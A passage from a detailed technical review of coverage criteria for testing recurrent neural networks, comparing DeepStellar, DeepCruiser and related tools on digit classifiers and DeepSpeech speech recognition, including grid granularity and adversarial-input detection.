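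testRNN's developers also measured how similar the failures from a single seed are. For each pair of failures, they calculated the cosine similarity between the changes made to the seed, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. On two seeds, the average similarity was 0.47 and 0.44 for DeepStellar, 0.28 and 0.29 for testRNN, and 0.60 and 0.56 for a gradient-based attack. DeepStellar's failures varied more than the attack's but still tended to change the image in similar ways. These figures cover only two seeds and come from the developers of a competing tool.

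Another option is to report the causes of failures instead of the inputs that trigger them. According to the survey by Guo and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that test generators tend to produce redundant failures from a limited set of transformations, and proposed testing for the transformations responsible. For a digit classifier, this might reduce tens of thousands of failures to a short list that a developer could act on more easily, with entries such as "rotation makes it confuse 4 with 9".

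None of these counts estimates how often the network would fail in use. Huang and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from operational testing, which uses typical inputs to measure a system's reliability. The LSTM misclassifies 134 of the 10,000 ordinary MNIST test images. The 87,596 failures do not change that estimate, because the loop was designed to find them.

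### Independent tests of coverage against failures

Huang and colleagues ran DeepStellar on an MNIST classifier of their own, with two LSTM layers. They again used 100 seeds, but fixed the number of tests at 100,000 instead of fixing the time:

| Strategy | BSCov | BTCov | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStellar, state guidance | 80% | 32% | 1,588 |
| DeepStellar, transition guidance | 82% | 63% | 1,661 |
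| testRNN, random mutation | 78% | 63% | 1,778 |
| testRNN, targeted mutation | 78% | 64% | 1,830 |

State guidance lost its two-to-one advantage. Transition guidance found 73 more failures, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five even if every test were independent. The lost advantage fits the idea that speed contributed to the original result, although the networks also differ. Doubling the share of transitions covered had little or no effect on the number of failures.

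testRNN's random mutation, which adds noise to the image, found more failures than either DeepStellar strategy. This comparison does not isolate the effect of guidance, because the two tools alter images differently.

Huang and colleagues suggest that some of DeepStellar's coverage targets may be impossible to reach, since 100,000 tests did not cover them. This can't be strictly true for BSCov and BTCov, because training inputs reached every state and transition that these criteria count. But mutants of 100 particular images may still be unable to reach some of them. In the original experiment, coverage stopped at 618 of the LSTM's 632 states under both kinds of guidance, which suggests such a limit.

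The RNN-Test experiments address the same question with different coverage criteria. One of them, cell state coverage, divides the range of an LSTM's cell values into five sections and measures how many values fall in each. Guo and colleagues used gradients to change inputs in directions that raise coverage, then measured how often the change made the output worse. On a network that corrects spelling, the output got worse for 78% of inputs when cell state coverage guided the changes, 74% when neuron coverage did and 65% when the changes were random. But on the same three sequence models, the correlations between coverage values and model performance were only weakly positive or were negative. Coverage can therefore help guide a search for errors even when the final coverage score is a poor indicator of how many were found.

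Guo and colleagues (2025) counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing, several of which found no reliable link between neuron-based coverage and errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven criteria with the number of faults in image networks and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

Recent work has not settled the matter for abstract states. The effect of coverage guidance on test generation is insufficiently explored, according to the survey, and the evidence for DeepStellar's criteria is still mainly the two MNIST experiments and Golshanrad and Faghih's comparison of accuracy in covered areas. In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues object that coverage research has relied almost entirely on adversarial examples. They also warn that a criterion that subsumes another, as BTCov subsumes BSCov,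 does not necessarily detect more faults.

Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating criteria on real faults or on networks with common mistakes deliberately introduced. In their small trial with 101 faulty versions of an image classifier, the ordinary test images exposed 44. Slightly perturbed copies, which the original network still classified correctly, exposed 46. The difference is small, but it suggests that the correctly classified mutants in DeepStellar's queue could be useful for checking later versions of a network, even though the DeepStellar experiment counts only the failures.

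Huang and colleagues came close to such a test for recurrent networks. They trained one digit classifier normally and another with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. For the digit 0, adding images with the trigger raised step-wise coverage from 0.18 to 0.25 on the backdoored network but did not change it on the normal one. They did not repeat the experiment with BSCov or BTCov.

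## Results on speech recognition

Handwritten digits are an easy case for a method meant for sequences, because every image has 28 rows and one correct label. Du and colleagues designed their criteria with speech recognition in mind, where recordings vary in length and the output is a whole sentence. They tested two releases of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, which is based on research at the Chinese company Baidu.

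### From sound to text

DeepSpeech first turns a recording into a sequence of short lists of numbers that describe its frequencies. Each step covers 20 milliseconds, so a three-second recording has 150 steps. A neural network takes this sequence and outputs, at each step, a score for every letter and for a "blank" that means no new letter. A search then combines these scores with a language model, trained only on text, to find a likely sentence. If the network's highest-scoring output is "this book is about sience", the language model can correct the spelling.

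Mozilla's *Streaming RNNs in TensorFlow* (2018) describes the network as three ordinary layers followed by a recurrent layer, another ordinary layer and an output layer. Only the recurrent layer has a hidden state, so state and transition coverage measure only that layer. In release 0.3.0, it holds about 34 million of the network's 47 million weights.

Coverage is measured on the recurrent network's states and transitions, so it cannot detect faults in the language model. The word error rate (WER) depends on the language model too, because it is calculated from the final text. A mutant can put the network into unfamiliar hidden states and still get a perfect transcript because the language model corrects the resulting errors.

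The two releases differ mainly in the recurrent layer. Release 0.1.1 has the bidirectional LSTM, with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state. Half of this LSTM reads the recording backwards from the end, so it can't start until the speaker has finished. Mozilla wanted live transcription, so it switched to a single forward LSTM with 2,048 numbers. The model file shrank from 468 to 180 megabytes, and the time to transcribe a three-second recording on a laptop fell from 9 seconds to 1.5.

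The newer release also had a higher WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings, 11% compared with 5.6% in Mozilla's *Deep Speech 0.1.1* release notes. But the older release's language model had accidentally included some of the test text. A reply in a Mozilla forum thread, *Benchmark results with v0.3.0?*, attributes the increase to both the smaller network and the removal of that text, without estimating the share of each. The included test text does not affect the hidden states, because the language model comes after the network.

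### DeepCruiser's audio transformations

For DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues chose transformations that imitate ordinary variation in speakers, rooms and microphones. They describe eight, in four categories:

| Category | Transformation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Change volume | Makes the whole recording louder or quieter |
| Volume | Low-pass filter | Weakens frequencies above a random cutoff |
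| Volume | High-pass filter | Weakens frequencies below a random cutoff |
| Speed | Change speed | Speeds the recording up or slows it down |
| Speed | Pitch shift | Raises or lowers the pitch |
| Clearness | Add white noise | Adds a random hiss |
| Unaffected | Trim | Removes silence at the beginning and end |
| Unaffected | Dynamic range compression | Brings loud and quiet sounds closer together |

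They also list a ninth under clearness, extracting the harmonic part of the sound, but do not describe or count it.

A single mild change rarely makes speech hard to understand, but several in a row might. DeepCruiser therefore allows at most one transformation each from the volume, speed and clearness categories. After a pitch shift, for example, it can add noise but cannot also change the speed. The formal rule also allows each of the two "unaffected" transformations once, but it permits no further changes after all three main categories have been used. A mutant is therefore at most five transformations from its seed, which prevents the kind of drift in which repeated small rotations turn a 6 into a 9.

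The rule limits the number of changes but not their strength. Du and colleagues set the strength conservatively but do not give the settings. A low-pass filter needs particular care because it can remove the high frequencies that carry much of the difference between "s" and "f". "Sail" and "fail" may then sound alike to a person as well, and the original transcript would no longer be a fair standard. Du and colleagues checked by hand that their seeds were clear recordings but do not report checking the mutants.

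### State overlap and word errors

The first experiment used 100 seed recordings and 100 mutants of each. It compared each mutant with its seed by trace similarity, which is the number of abstract states that both traces visit divided by the number that at least one visits. On the (3, 10) grid, more than 90% of the similarities were at least 0.3, and more than 5% were at least 0.9. On the (3, 100) grid, more than 85% were at most 0.1.

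Du and colleagues then took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.3.0 transcribed perfectly and again made 10,000 mutants. Mutants with a higher word error rate tended to share fewer states with their seeds, and the tendency was clearer on finer grids. They call this a strong correlation but show it only as a plot. DeepStellar makes a similar comparison for the same recogniser, between state overlap and differences in the transcript, and reports rank correlations between −0.36 and −0.62, depending on the grid.

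The strength of the distortion could explain much of this link. Heavy noise changes the hidden states and also makes words harder to recognise, so overlap would fall and WER would rise even if the abstract states contained no further information about errors. A better test would compare mutants made with the same transformation at the same strength and check whether those with less overlap still have more errors.

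Du and colleagues also conclude that raising basic state coverage (BSCov) should expose more errors. The experiment does not establish this, because a mutant can differ from its own seed without adding coverage. Suppose the seeds on the four-by-four grid have the traces 00-10-11-21 and 00-01-11-21, and a mutant of the first has the trace of the second. Its similarity to its own seed is only 3/5, but it covers nothing new. A mutant that leaves the training region entirely would overlap even less with its seed, and it would not increase BSCov either.

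### Twelve hours of guided testing

Du and colleagues next ran DeepCruiser for 12 hours on each of four grids, starting from 100 recordings and using BSCov, the only criterion they evaluated, as guidance. The last column below follows from the reported percentages:

| Grid | States in training region | BSCov of seeds | BSCov after 12 hours | States added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10) | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | about 95 |
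| (3, 20) | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | about 670 |
| (3, 50) | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | about 9,700 |
| (3, 100) | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | about 60,000 |

The paper describes the tool as more effective on finer grids, where the relative increase in coverage is larger (416% on the finest grid and 66% on the coarsest). Most of that difference comes from lower initial coverage on the finer grids. In percentage points, the increases are much closer, between 17 and 24.

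The average WER of the generated recordings was also higher on finer grids. This may be because the tool can keep more mutants on those grids. On the coarsest grid it kept at most about 95 in 12 hours, since each had to cover a new state. On the finest it could have kept tens of thousands, and mutating those again would have added more distortion. Du and colleagues don't report how many tests failed or the WER threshold for counting a test as failed.

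The larger gap in the experiment is the lack of an unguided baseline. The table shows that 12 hours of mutation raises coverage, but random mutation would raise it too, so the table doesn't show how much the guidance contributed. DeepStellar later included a comparison with random testing, but only on digit classifiers.

Guo and colleagues provide a partial substitute in RNN-Test, using 20 recordings and DeepSpeech 0.1.1. They counted how often a change to the recording made the transcript worse:

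| What guided the change | Share that made the transcript worse |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 41% |
| Neuron coverage alone | 10% |
| Hidden state coverage alone | 40% |
| Cell state coverage alone | 55% |
| A gradient-based search for errors | 90% |
| The same search plus any one of the three coverage measures | 90% |

Their own method, which combines a different error search with state coverage, reached 100%. Coverage guidance alone was about as good as random noise in one version and somewhat better in another, which shows why DeepCruiser needed a baseline. Searching directly for errors worked much better than coverage guidance or noise. The coverage criteria here count individual values in the LSTM rather than cells of a grid, and 20 recordings are very few, so the results are weak evidence of how BSCov would have done.

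Another comparison raises doubts about the value of the 12 hours. In DeepStellar, 100 unmutated recordings reached a BSCov of 67.9% on the (3, 10) grid for DeepSpeech 0.1.1. In DeepCruiser, the seeds and mutants together reached only 43.2% on the same kind of grid for DeepSpeech 0.3.0, although the training regions were similar in size. The networks and recordings differ, and Du and colleagues do not discuss the gap. But training recordings reached every cell in the training region, so collecting more varied speech may be an easier way to cover the remaining cells than distorting the same 100 sentences.

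### Adversarial recordings in DeepStellar

For DeepStellar, Du and colleagues tested whether adversarial recordings raise coverage more than harmless changes do. They used the Common Voice profile of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and started with 100 test recordings that the network transcribed perfectly. An attack program altered each recording almost inaudibly to make the network output a chosen command instead. Repeating this for 11 commands gave 1,100 adversarial recordings. Producing them took 12 days on four graphics processors, or about an hour of processor time per recording.

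For comparison, they made 10,000 perturbed recordings from the same 100 by changing speed or volume, filtering frequencies, or mixing in noise, and selected 1,100 of them. These could contain transcription errors, but generally fewer than the adversarial ones. The coverage scores, including basic and weighted transition coverage (BTCov and WTCov), were:

| Grid | Test set | BSCov | BTCov | WTCov |
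|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10) | 100 ordinary | 67.9% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| (3, 10) | With 1,100 perturbed | 74.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |
| (3, 10) | With 1,100 adversarial | 74.1% | 44.0% | 98.6% |
| (6, 10) | 100 ordinary | 13.7% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| (6, 10) | With 1,100 perturbed | 26.0% | 3.4% | 49.4% |
| (6, 10) | With 1,100 adversarial | 35.4% | 6.4% | 53.0% |
| (6, 20) | 100 ordinary | 1.7% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
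| (6, 20) | With 1,100 perturbed | 7.2% | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| (6, 20) | With 1,100 adversarial | 13.9% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

The adversarial recordings make the test set 12 times as large, so comparing the adversarial rows with the ordinary ones would greatly exaggerate the effect of the attack. The perturbed rows are a better baseline because they add the same number of recordings. On the (6, 10) grid, the adversarial recordings raised BSCov by 21.7 percentage points and the perturbed ones raised it by 12.3, so more than half of the increase could come from adding altered copies of any kind. For BTCov, the increases were 5.6 and 2.6 points, so the adversarial recordings added about twice as much.

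The advantage depends on the grid and the criterion. On the (3, 10) grid, it held for transitions but not for states. On the (6, 20) grid, the adversarial set had much higher state coverage, equal BTCov and lower WTCov.

In the profile, the (6, 20) grid has 1,373,236 states and about 23 million transitions. The set with adversarial recordings visited about 191,000 of those states but, even allowing for rounding, fewer than 104,000 of those transitions. It must therefore have reached more than 86,000 known states only by transitions that never occurred in profiling. The attack seems to have moved the hidden state between known states by new transitions. BTCov doesn't count such transitions, so on this grid it leaves out what may be the most distinctive effect of the attack.

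Adversarial recordings also left the training region more often than perturbed recordings did. On the two finer grids, 3-step boundary coverage (3-SBCov) was 0.1% and 0.2% for the adversarial recordings and 0.0% for the perturbed ones. The total number of cells is very large, so even 0.1% may represent thousands of cells.

The comparison with perturbed recordings controls for the number of recordings and the choice of sentences, but not for how much the sound changed. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) controls for this by matching each adversarial change to a harmless addition, such as background chatter or a competing speaker, of the same strength relative to the speech. The levels range from very noisy to almost clean. With this matching, a difference in hidden states could not arise just because one recording had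 more added sound.

Du and colleagues also had no control set of fresh ordinary recordings, although they selected 1,100 of them for a separate experiment on detecting attacks. A rough estimate suggests that a varied control set might well have raised BSCov as much as the attacks did. On the (6, 20) grid, each of the original 100 recordings visited at least 233 known states on average. Together they had a weighted state coverage of only 22.9%, so about three quarters of the hidden states in another ordinary recording should fall in uncovered cells. That would add roughly 180 new states, compared with an average of 152 for each adversarial recording and 69 for each perturbed one, although the gain would shrink as more recordings accumulated.

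High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test set contains adversarial recordings, and the experiment doesn't show that raising coverage would find them. Du and colleagues suggest that the adversarial recordings scored higher because their average word error rate was higher.

DeepSpeech 0.3.0 has no adversarial set because the attack program was not compatible with that release. Du and colleagues do not give the cause. Mozilla had replaced the recurrent layer by then, and its release notes also list an update to TensorFlow, the library that runs the network. Either change could have broken the attack program, which has to calculate gradients through the whole recogniser. The adversarial comparison for speech therefore covers only one network, which is not the one used in DeepCruiser's guided tests.

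### DeepSpeech and its replacements

Mozilla has since discontinued DeepSpeech, and its repository, *Project DeepSpeech*, became read-only on 19 June 2025. Coqui, which built a successor from the same code, has also stopped maintaining its version and says attention has shifted to newer models such as OpenAI's Whisper.

Whisper is a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate different parts of a sequence directly, instead of passing one hidden state along it. Most leading recognisers have an encoder, which analyses the sound, and a decoder, which produces the text. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted the encoder designs of 60 open models on a public ranking. Of these models, 24 had encoders based on the Conformer, which combines attention with convolution, 20 used Whisper's encoder, 13 used encoders first trained on unlabelled speech, and three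 had custom designs. There was no category for recurrent encoders.

The four most accurate systems for English combined a Conformer encoder with a large language model decoder. The best had an average WER of 5.63% on tests that included meetings and company earnings calls. Newer releases have similar designs. OpenASR's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*, for example, has a large Conformer encoder and a small transformer decoder.

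Some decoders still use recurrence. Eight of the 60 entries used a recurrent neural network transducer or a faster variant of it, and one of these, NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, ranked fifth, with a WER of 6.05%. In this design, a small network, traditionally an LSTM, keeps track of the text produced so far. A tester could build an abstract model of this network's hidden states, much as Du and colleagues did.

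Coverage scores would mean something different for a transducer, though. DeepSpeech's hidden state depends on the audio, so a new accent or a noisy room can change its trace even when the transcript stays the same. The LSTM in a transducer receives only previous output, so two speakers with different accents would produce identical traces if the recogniser transcribed them identically. Coverage would measure the variety of the transcripts, which a tester could assess more easily from the text.

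The coverage figures from DeepSpeech have no direct counterpart for most current recognisers. They would be a weak guide even to another recurrent recogniser, because the scores change so much between two releases of DeepSpeech and between grids for the same release.

### Testing recognisers in 2026

Current tests mostly vary the speech under controlled conditions and evaluate the transcript. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used recognisers in four languages. It added specific problems, such as echo, distance from the microphone and telephone compression, to recordings of real people. It also tested speech from children, older adults and accented speakers, as well as very short utterances and recordings cut off mid-sentence.

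The average error rate on read English sentences rose from 4.1% to 9.5% with echo, 15.8% with a distant microphone and 15.6% with clipping, which flattens the loudest parts of the sound. Short bursts of noise between pieces of speech raised the rate only to 6.7% on read sentences, but from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversational English and to 140.5% on Korean conversation. Recognisers often produced plausible text that nobody had spoken, and an error rate can exceed 100% because invented words or characters count as errors.

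DeepCruiser's approach of altering a recording while keeping its transcript is still in use. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) provides altered versions of the LibriSpeech test recordings and of a Spanish set, so that researchers can test different recognisers on the same changes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, combines accents with the compression and missing data of a poor internet call. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) includes emotional speech and overlapping speakers, which are hard to produce with a filter.

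DeepCruiser's transformations are now more dated than its approach. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), random noise ten decibels quieter than the speech had little effect on the overall WER of current recognisers, while strong echo raised it for some of them. DeepCruiser can add noise, but it cannot add echo or insert noise between words, so a tester who reused its transformations unchanged would miss two of the conditions that now cause problems.

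Some researchers still search automatically for difficult inputs, but without looking inside the recogniser. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) presents GATAS, a tool that uses a text-to-speech program to speak a written sentence. GATAS shifts the program's internal representation of individual speech sounds towards random values, and keeps the versions that best combine a wrong transcript with natural-sounding speech. Against Whisper, it succeeded for 98% of the sentences. Listeners rated the technical quality of the altered speech at 4.81, compared with 4.92 for unaltered speech. A version that mixed noise directly into the recording succeeded 99% of the time, but only by ruining the sound.

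Wilbrand Peña and colleagues criticise metamorphic testing of speech for repeatedly corrupting existing recordings instead of creating new ones. This criticism applies to DeepCruiser, whose test recordings all still contained the same 100 sentences from the same speakers after 12 hours of guided mutation. Better coverage guidance could not have added a new word or a real accent.

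## How the choice of grid changes the result

A tester can change a coverage score a great deal by choosing another grid, without touching the network or the tests. In the running example, suppose the tester halves the number of intervals on each axis. Intervals 0 and 1 merge into a new interval 0, and intervals 2 and 3 into a new interval 1. The five traces become:

| Trace | Four-by-four grid | Two-by-two grid |
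|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 00-10-11-21 | 00-00-00-10 |
| B (training) | 00-10-11-12 | 00-00-00-01 |
| C (training) | 00-01-11-21 | 00-00-00-10 |
| D (test) | 00-10-11-12 | 00-00-00-01 |
| E (test) | 00-10-20-21 | 00-00-10-10 |

On the coarser grid, the training traces visit three of the four cells and take three transitions (00 → 00, 00 → 01 and 00 → 10). The two tests cover all of these cells and transitions, so basic state coverage (BSCov) rises from 5/6 to 100% and basic transition coverage (BTCov) from 50% to 100%. The old cell 20, which only a test had visited, now lies inside the new cell 10, which the training traces visit. Test E therefore no longer leaves the training region. The only transition it takes that no training trace took is the self-transition 10 → 10, which BTCov ignores.

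A very fine grid has the opposite effect. Suppose the hidden states after the shared starting vector all differ, and the cells are small enough to separate them. The training region then has ten states and nine transitions. The tests share only the starting state with it, so BSCov is 1/10 and BTCov is 0.

Coarser grids usually give higher scores, but they can also give lower ones. Suppose a test set covers two of four states. If the two covered states merge, the score falls from 2/4 to 1/3. If the two uncovered states merge instead, it rises to 2/3. So no formula can convert a score on one grid into a score on another.

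### Thirteen grids on two networks

In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues built an abstract model of each network with 13 configurations. For the speech recogniser DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and the LSTM digit classifier, the models had these sizes:

| Grid (k, m) | Speech: states | Speech: transitions | Transitions per state | Digits: states | Digits: transitions | Transitions per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
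| (2, 5) | 26 | 187 | 7.2 | 28 | 162 | 5.8 |
| (2, 10) | 88 | 1,067 | 12.1 | 93 | 745 | 8.0 |
| (2, 20) | 325 | 8,185 | 25.2 | 340 | 4,531 | 13.3 |
| (2, 40) | 1,221 | 74,936 | 61.4 | 1,267 | 27,657 | 21.8 |
| (2, 80) | 4,700 | 733,007 | 156.0 | 4,719 | 105,529 | 22.4 |
| (3, 5) | 107 | 1,416 | 13.2 | 109 | 938 | 8.6 |
| (3, 10) | 595 | 13,643 | 22.9 | 632 | 6,186 | 9.8 |
| (3, 20) | 3,811 | 179,925 | 47.2 | 3,806 | 39,148 | 10.3 |
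| (3, 40) | 26,154 | 2,480,927 | 94.9 | 21,458 | 128,225 | 6.0 |
| (3, 80) | 183,724 | 18,408,782 | 100.2 | 78,259 | 200,567 | 2.6 |
| (6, 10) | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | 39.2 | 24,276 | 96,749 | 4.0 |
| (6, 20) | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 | 16.8 | 110,325 | 185,223 | 1.7 |
| (6, 40) | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | 2.4 | 194,765 | 213,978 | 1.1 |

The two networks have almost the same number of states on the coarse grids, although one transcribes speech and the other reads digits. Both fill most of the available cells, so the counts mainly reflect grid size. The recogniser's hidden states occupy 88% of the cells at (2, 10) and 59.5% at (3, 10), but only 6.6% at (6, 10) and about 0.4% at (6, 40).

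Doubling m splits each cell into 2ᵏ smaller ones, so the number of states can grow by a factor of about 2ᵏ at most. With three components the limit is 8, and the recogniser's number of states grows almost that much, 6.9-fold from (3, 20) to (3, 40) and 7.0-fold from (3, 40) to (3, 80). With six components the limit is 64, but the number of states grows only 21-fold and then 12-fold. Part of this shortfall reflects real structure, because hidden states need not spread through a six-dimensional box. The declining growth also suggests that the data are running out, since splitting a cell that contains only one or two training vectors can't produce many more visited cells. A tester can check for this with the profiling data alone, before running any tests.

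The number of transitions per state also rises at first as the grid gets finer, because smaller cells give the hidden state more cells to move to. It falls again on the finest grids because a state that the network left only once during training has only one recorded outgoing transition.

On fine grids, coverage mostly measures whether a test nearly repeats a step from the training data. DeepSpeech 0.3.0 has 37.6 million recorded transitions at (6, 40). If its profile contained the roughly 44 million hidden states that Du and colleagues collected for DeepCruiser, as the matching state counts suggest, each transition occurred only about 1.2 times on average in training. A test covers one of these transitions only if one of its steps both starts and ends in the same fortieth of the range as a training step on all six axes.

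The digit counts also fit a profile of around 10,000 images much better than the 60,000 training images that Du and colleagues describe. For the GRU classifier, the number of states more than doubles between (3, 80) and (6, 40), from 101,417 to 215,680, but the number of transitions rises by only 2%, to 223,505. Nearly every move in the profile, apart from those in the shared blank rows, must therefore already have been distinct at (3, 80). With 60,000 images, that would be fewer than four distinct moves per image, although the digit usually takes up about 20 of the 28 rows.

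### Trace similarity as a test of granularity

A coverage score can't show whether its grid is a good one, because there is no independently correct score to compare it with. Du and colleagues instead used trace similarity, as in DeepCruiser, because they could check it against the network's outputs. For two inputs x and y, the state version and a new transition version are:

STSim(x, y) = |Ŝₓ ∩ Ŝ_y| / |Ŝₓ ∪ Ŝ_y|

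TTSim(x, y) = |δ̂ₓ ∩ δ̂_y| / |δ̂ₓ ∪ δ̂_y|

Here Ŝₓ is the set of abstract states that x visits, and δ̂ₓ is the set of abstract transitions it takes. Both measures range from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). Training trace A and test trace E together visit five distinct states and share three, so STSim is 3/5. They together take five distinct transitions and share one, so TTSim is 1/5. On the two-by-two grid, the same pair has an STSim of 1 and a TTSim of 2/3. For the two spoken sentences that end in "science" and "literature", Du and colleagues report an STSim of 0.71 and a TTSim of 0.64 at (3, 5).

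On a useful grid, the traces of two inputs should overlap more when the network processes them similarly. The first check used the 10,000 perturbed recordings made from 100 originals that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly. For each perturbed recording, Du and colleagues measured how similar its trace was to the original's and counted the words that had changed in the transcript. They compared the two measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if more words always change as the similarity falls, and 0 if the two have no consistent relation.

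The second check was to detect adversarial recordings. The detector runs the recogniser's transcript through a text-to-speech program and compares the trace of the synthetic speech with that of the original recording. The traces should overlap more if the recording contains the transcribed words. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 800 ordinary and 800 adversarial recordings and tested it on 300 of each, using commands that were not in the training set.

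They scored the detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The results for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 were:

| Grid (k, m) | Correlation, states | Correlation, transitions | AUROC, states | AUROC, transitions |
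|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | −0.25 | −0.28 | 49.8% | 67.7% |
| (2, 10) | −0.27 | −0.35 | 59.5% | 84.7% |
| (2, 20) | −0.35 | −0.38 | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| (2, 40) | −0.37 | −0.26 | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| (2, 80) | −0.30 | −0.16 | 70.3% | 50.0% |
| (3, 5) | −0.34 | −0.38 | 69.4% | 85.4% |
| (3, 10) | −0.39 | −0.39 | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| (3, 20) | −0.38 | −0.34 | 85.3% | 50.0% |
| (3, 40) | −0.31 | −0.15 | 50.5% | 50.0% |
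| (3, 80) | −0.23 | −0.09 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| (6, 10) | −0.54 | −0.47 | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| (6, 20) | −0.40 | −0.24 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| (6, 40) | −0.06 | −0.06 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The correlation is strongest at (6, 10), where it is −0.54 for states, and nearly disappears at (6, 40). Du and colleagues note that every correlation is statistically significant, but with 10,000 recordings even a correlation of −0.06 is significant, and that is far too weak to be useful in practice.

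State-based detection works best at (3, 10) and is no better than guessing at (2, 5) and (3, 80). At (2, 5), the model has only 26 states and a three-second recording has 150 steps, so most recordings probably visit nearly all the common states, whatever the words. At (3, 80), the grid is so fine that differences in pitch, pace and background noise between a synthetic voice and the speaker put most hidden states in different cells, even when the words are the same. An ordinary recording then has as little in common with its synthetic reading as an adversarial one does.

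Transition-based detection fails on coarser grids than state-based detection because each grid has many more transitions than states. All eight AUROC values above 80% come from models with 325 to 13,643 states (for state-based detection) or transitions (for transition-based detection). The number of states or transitions doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the model at (2, 80) has 4,700 states, well within that range, and an AUROC of only 70.3%.

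At (6, 10), transition similarity has its strongest correlation with transcript differences, but its AUROC is exactly 50%. The two checks compare different pairs of recordings. A perturbed recording has the same speaker and much the same timing as its original, so that pair can share transitions on a grid where a person and a synthetic voice share hardly any.

Eleven of the 26 AUROC values are exactly 50.00%. Random scores would give values slightly above or below that, so in these cases the detector probably gave every recording the same score. Zero overlap everywhere would explain this on the finest grids. That explanation is less convincing at (2, 40), where the model has only 1,221 states and transition-based detection had worked well on the next coarser grid. There, the classifier may have failed to use small remaining differences in similarity.

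For speech, Du and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 89%, the best of the 26 values, which they chose after seeing the test results. With 300 recordings of each kind, a difference of two or three points could also be due to chance. New recordings would probably give a somewhat lower figure. Du and colleagues acknowledge in their short paper on the software that detection depends on selecting a suitable abstract model, but someone facing an unfamiliar attack has no adversarial recordings to select one with.

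### The best grid depends on the task

On the LSTM digit classifier, Du and colleagues compared each image with 50 training images of the digit that the classifier had predicted. Detection was better than guessing on every grid, with AUROC between 72.6% and 96.6% across three attacks (FGSM, BIM and DeepFool). For all three, state similarity worked best at (3, 80), the grid on which speech detection failed completely.

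This may be partly because the references were real training images, with the same blank margins and similar strokes. Averaging over 50 of them also preserves small differences that a single comparison could miss.

The high scores on fine grids may come from the detector reacting to faint noise in the image background. FGSM and BIM can change nearly every pixel slightly, including those in the blank rows above the digit. On a fine grid, these changes could move the hidden state into unusual cells before the network has read any of the digit. A much simpler check could detect that the background is not quite black.

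A coarse grid did better in another experiment on the same classifier. Du and colleagues compared altered images with their originals to see whether harmless alterations preserved more of the trace than adversarial ones. They used the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which counts the pairs of one harmless and one adversarial image in which the harmless one has the higher similarity. For states, U was highest at (3, 5), at 311 million, and second lowest, at 217 million, at (3, 80), the grid that worked best for detection. Harmless changes such as shifting or rotating a digit also alter most of its rows, so on a fine grid they may reduce the overlap about as much as an attack does.

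These U values are usable only for comparing grids. Du and colleagues describe two groups of 10,000 images, which form 100 million pairs, so U could not exceed 100 million. Reported values are higher, so either the groups were larger than described or the calculation was different.

A tester can't use one grid for a network for every purpose. In *Marble*, Du and colleagues instead refined the abstraction until its error on a particular task fell below a threshold.

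### Coverage of the digit classifier on three grids

For the coverage experiment, Du and colleagues selected the grids on which trace similarity had been most sensitive to small changes. On the LSTM digit classifier these were (2, 5), (3, 5) and (3, 10). They scored 100 ordinary test images, then added 10,000 adversarial ones. The last column is 3-step boundary coverage (3-SBCov):

| Grid | Test set | BSCov | BTCov | 3-SBCov |
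|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 100 ordinary | 85.7% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| (2, 5) | With 10,000 adversarial | 85.7% | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| (3, 5) | 100 ordinary | 71.6% | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| (3, 5) | With 10,000 adversarial | 89.0% | 76.7% | 0.4% |
| (3, 10) | 100 ordinary | 54.6% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| (3, 10) | With 10,000 adversarial | 81.8% | 60.3% | 1.5% |

On the coarsest grid, (2, 5), the adversarial images visit no new abstract states. On the finest of the three grids, they add 172 to the 345 that the ordinary images cover. The hidden states are the same in both cases, but the coarsest grid doesn't register differences between adversarial and ordinary images along the third component or within its larger cells.

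With the adversarial images included, BSCov rises from 85.7% on the (2, 5) grid to 89.0% on the finer (3, 5) grid, then falls to 81.8% on the next. The score rises at first because the share of uncovered states shrinks, from 4 of 28 to 12 of 109.

Du and colleagues had 10,000 perturbed images that the classifier still recognised correctly, which would have been a suitable control for the size of the adversarial set. They left these images out because they were benign, but the control needed benign images.

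The test-generation experiment suggests that such a control might also have raised BSCov. With the same classifier at (3, 10), BSCov reached 86.2% with random mutation and 97.8% with state guidance, probably counting only mutants that the classifier got right. Both scores are higher than the 81.8% with adversarial images. Images can evidently reach most of the remaining states without causing an error, so the rise from 54.6% to 81.8% is poor evidence that BSCov is sensitive to errors in particular.

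### Whether a finer grid is better

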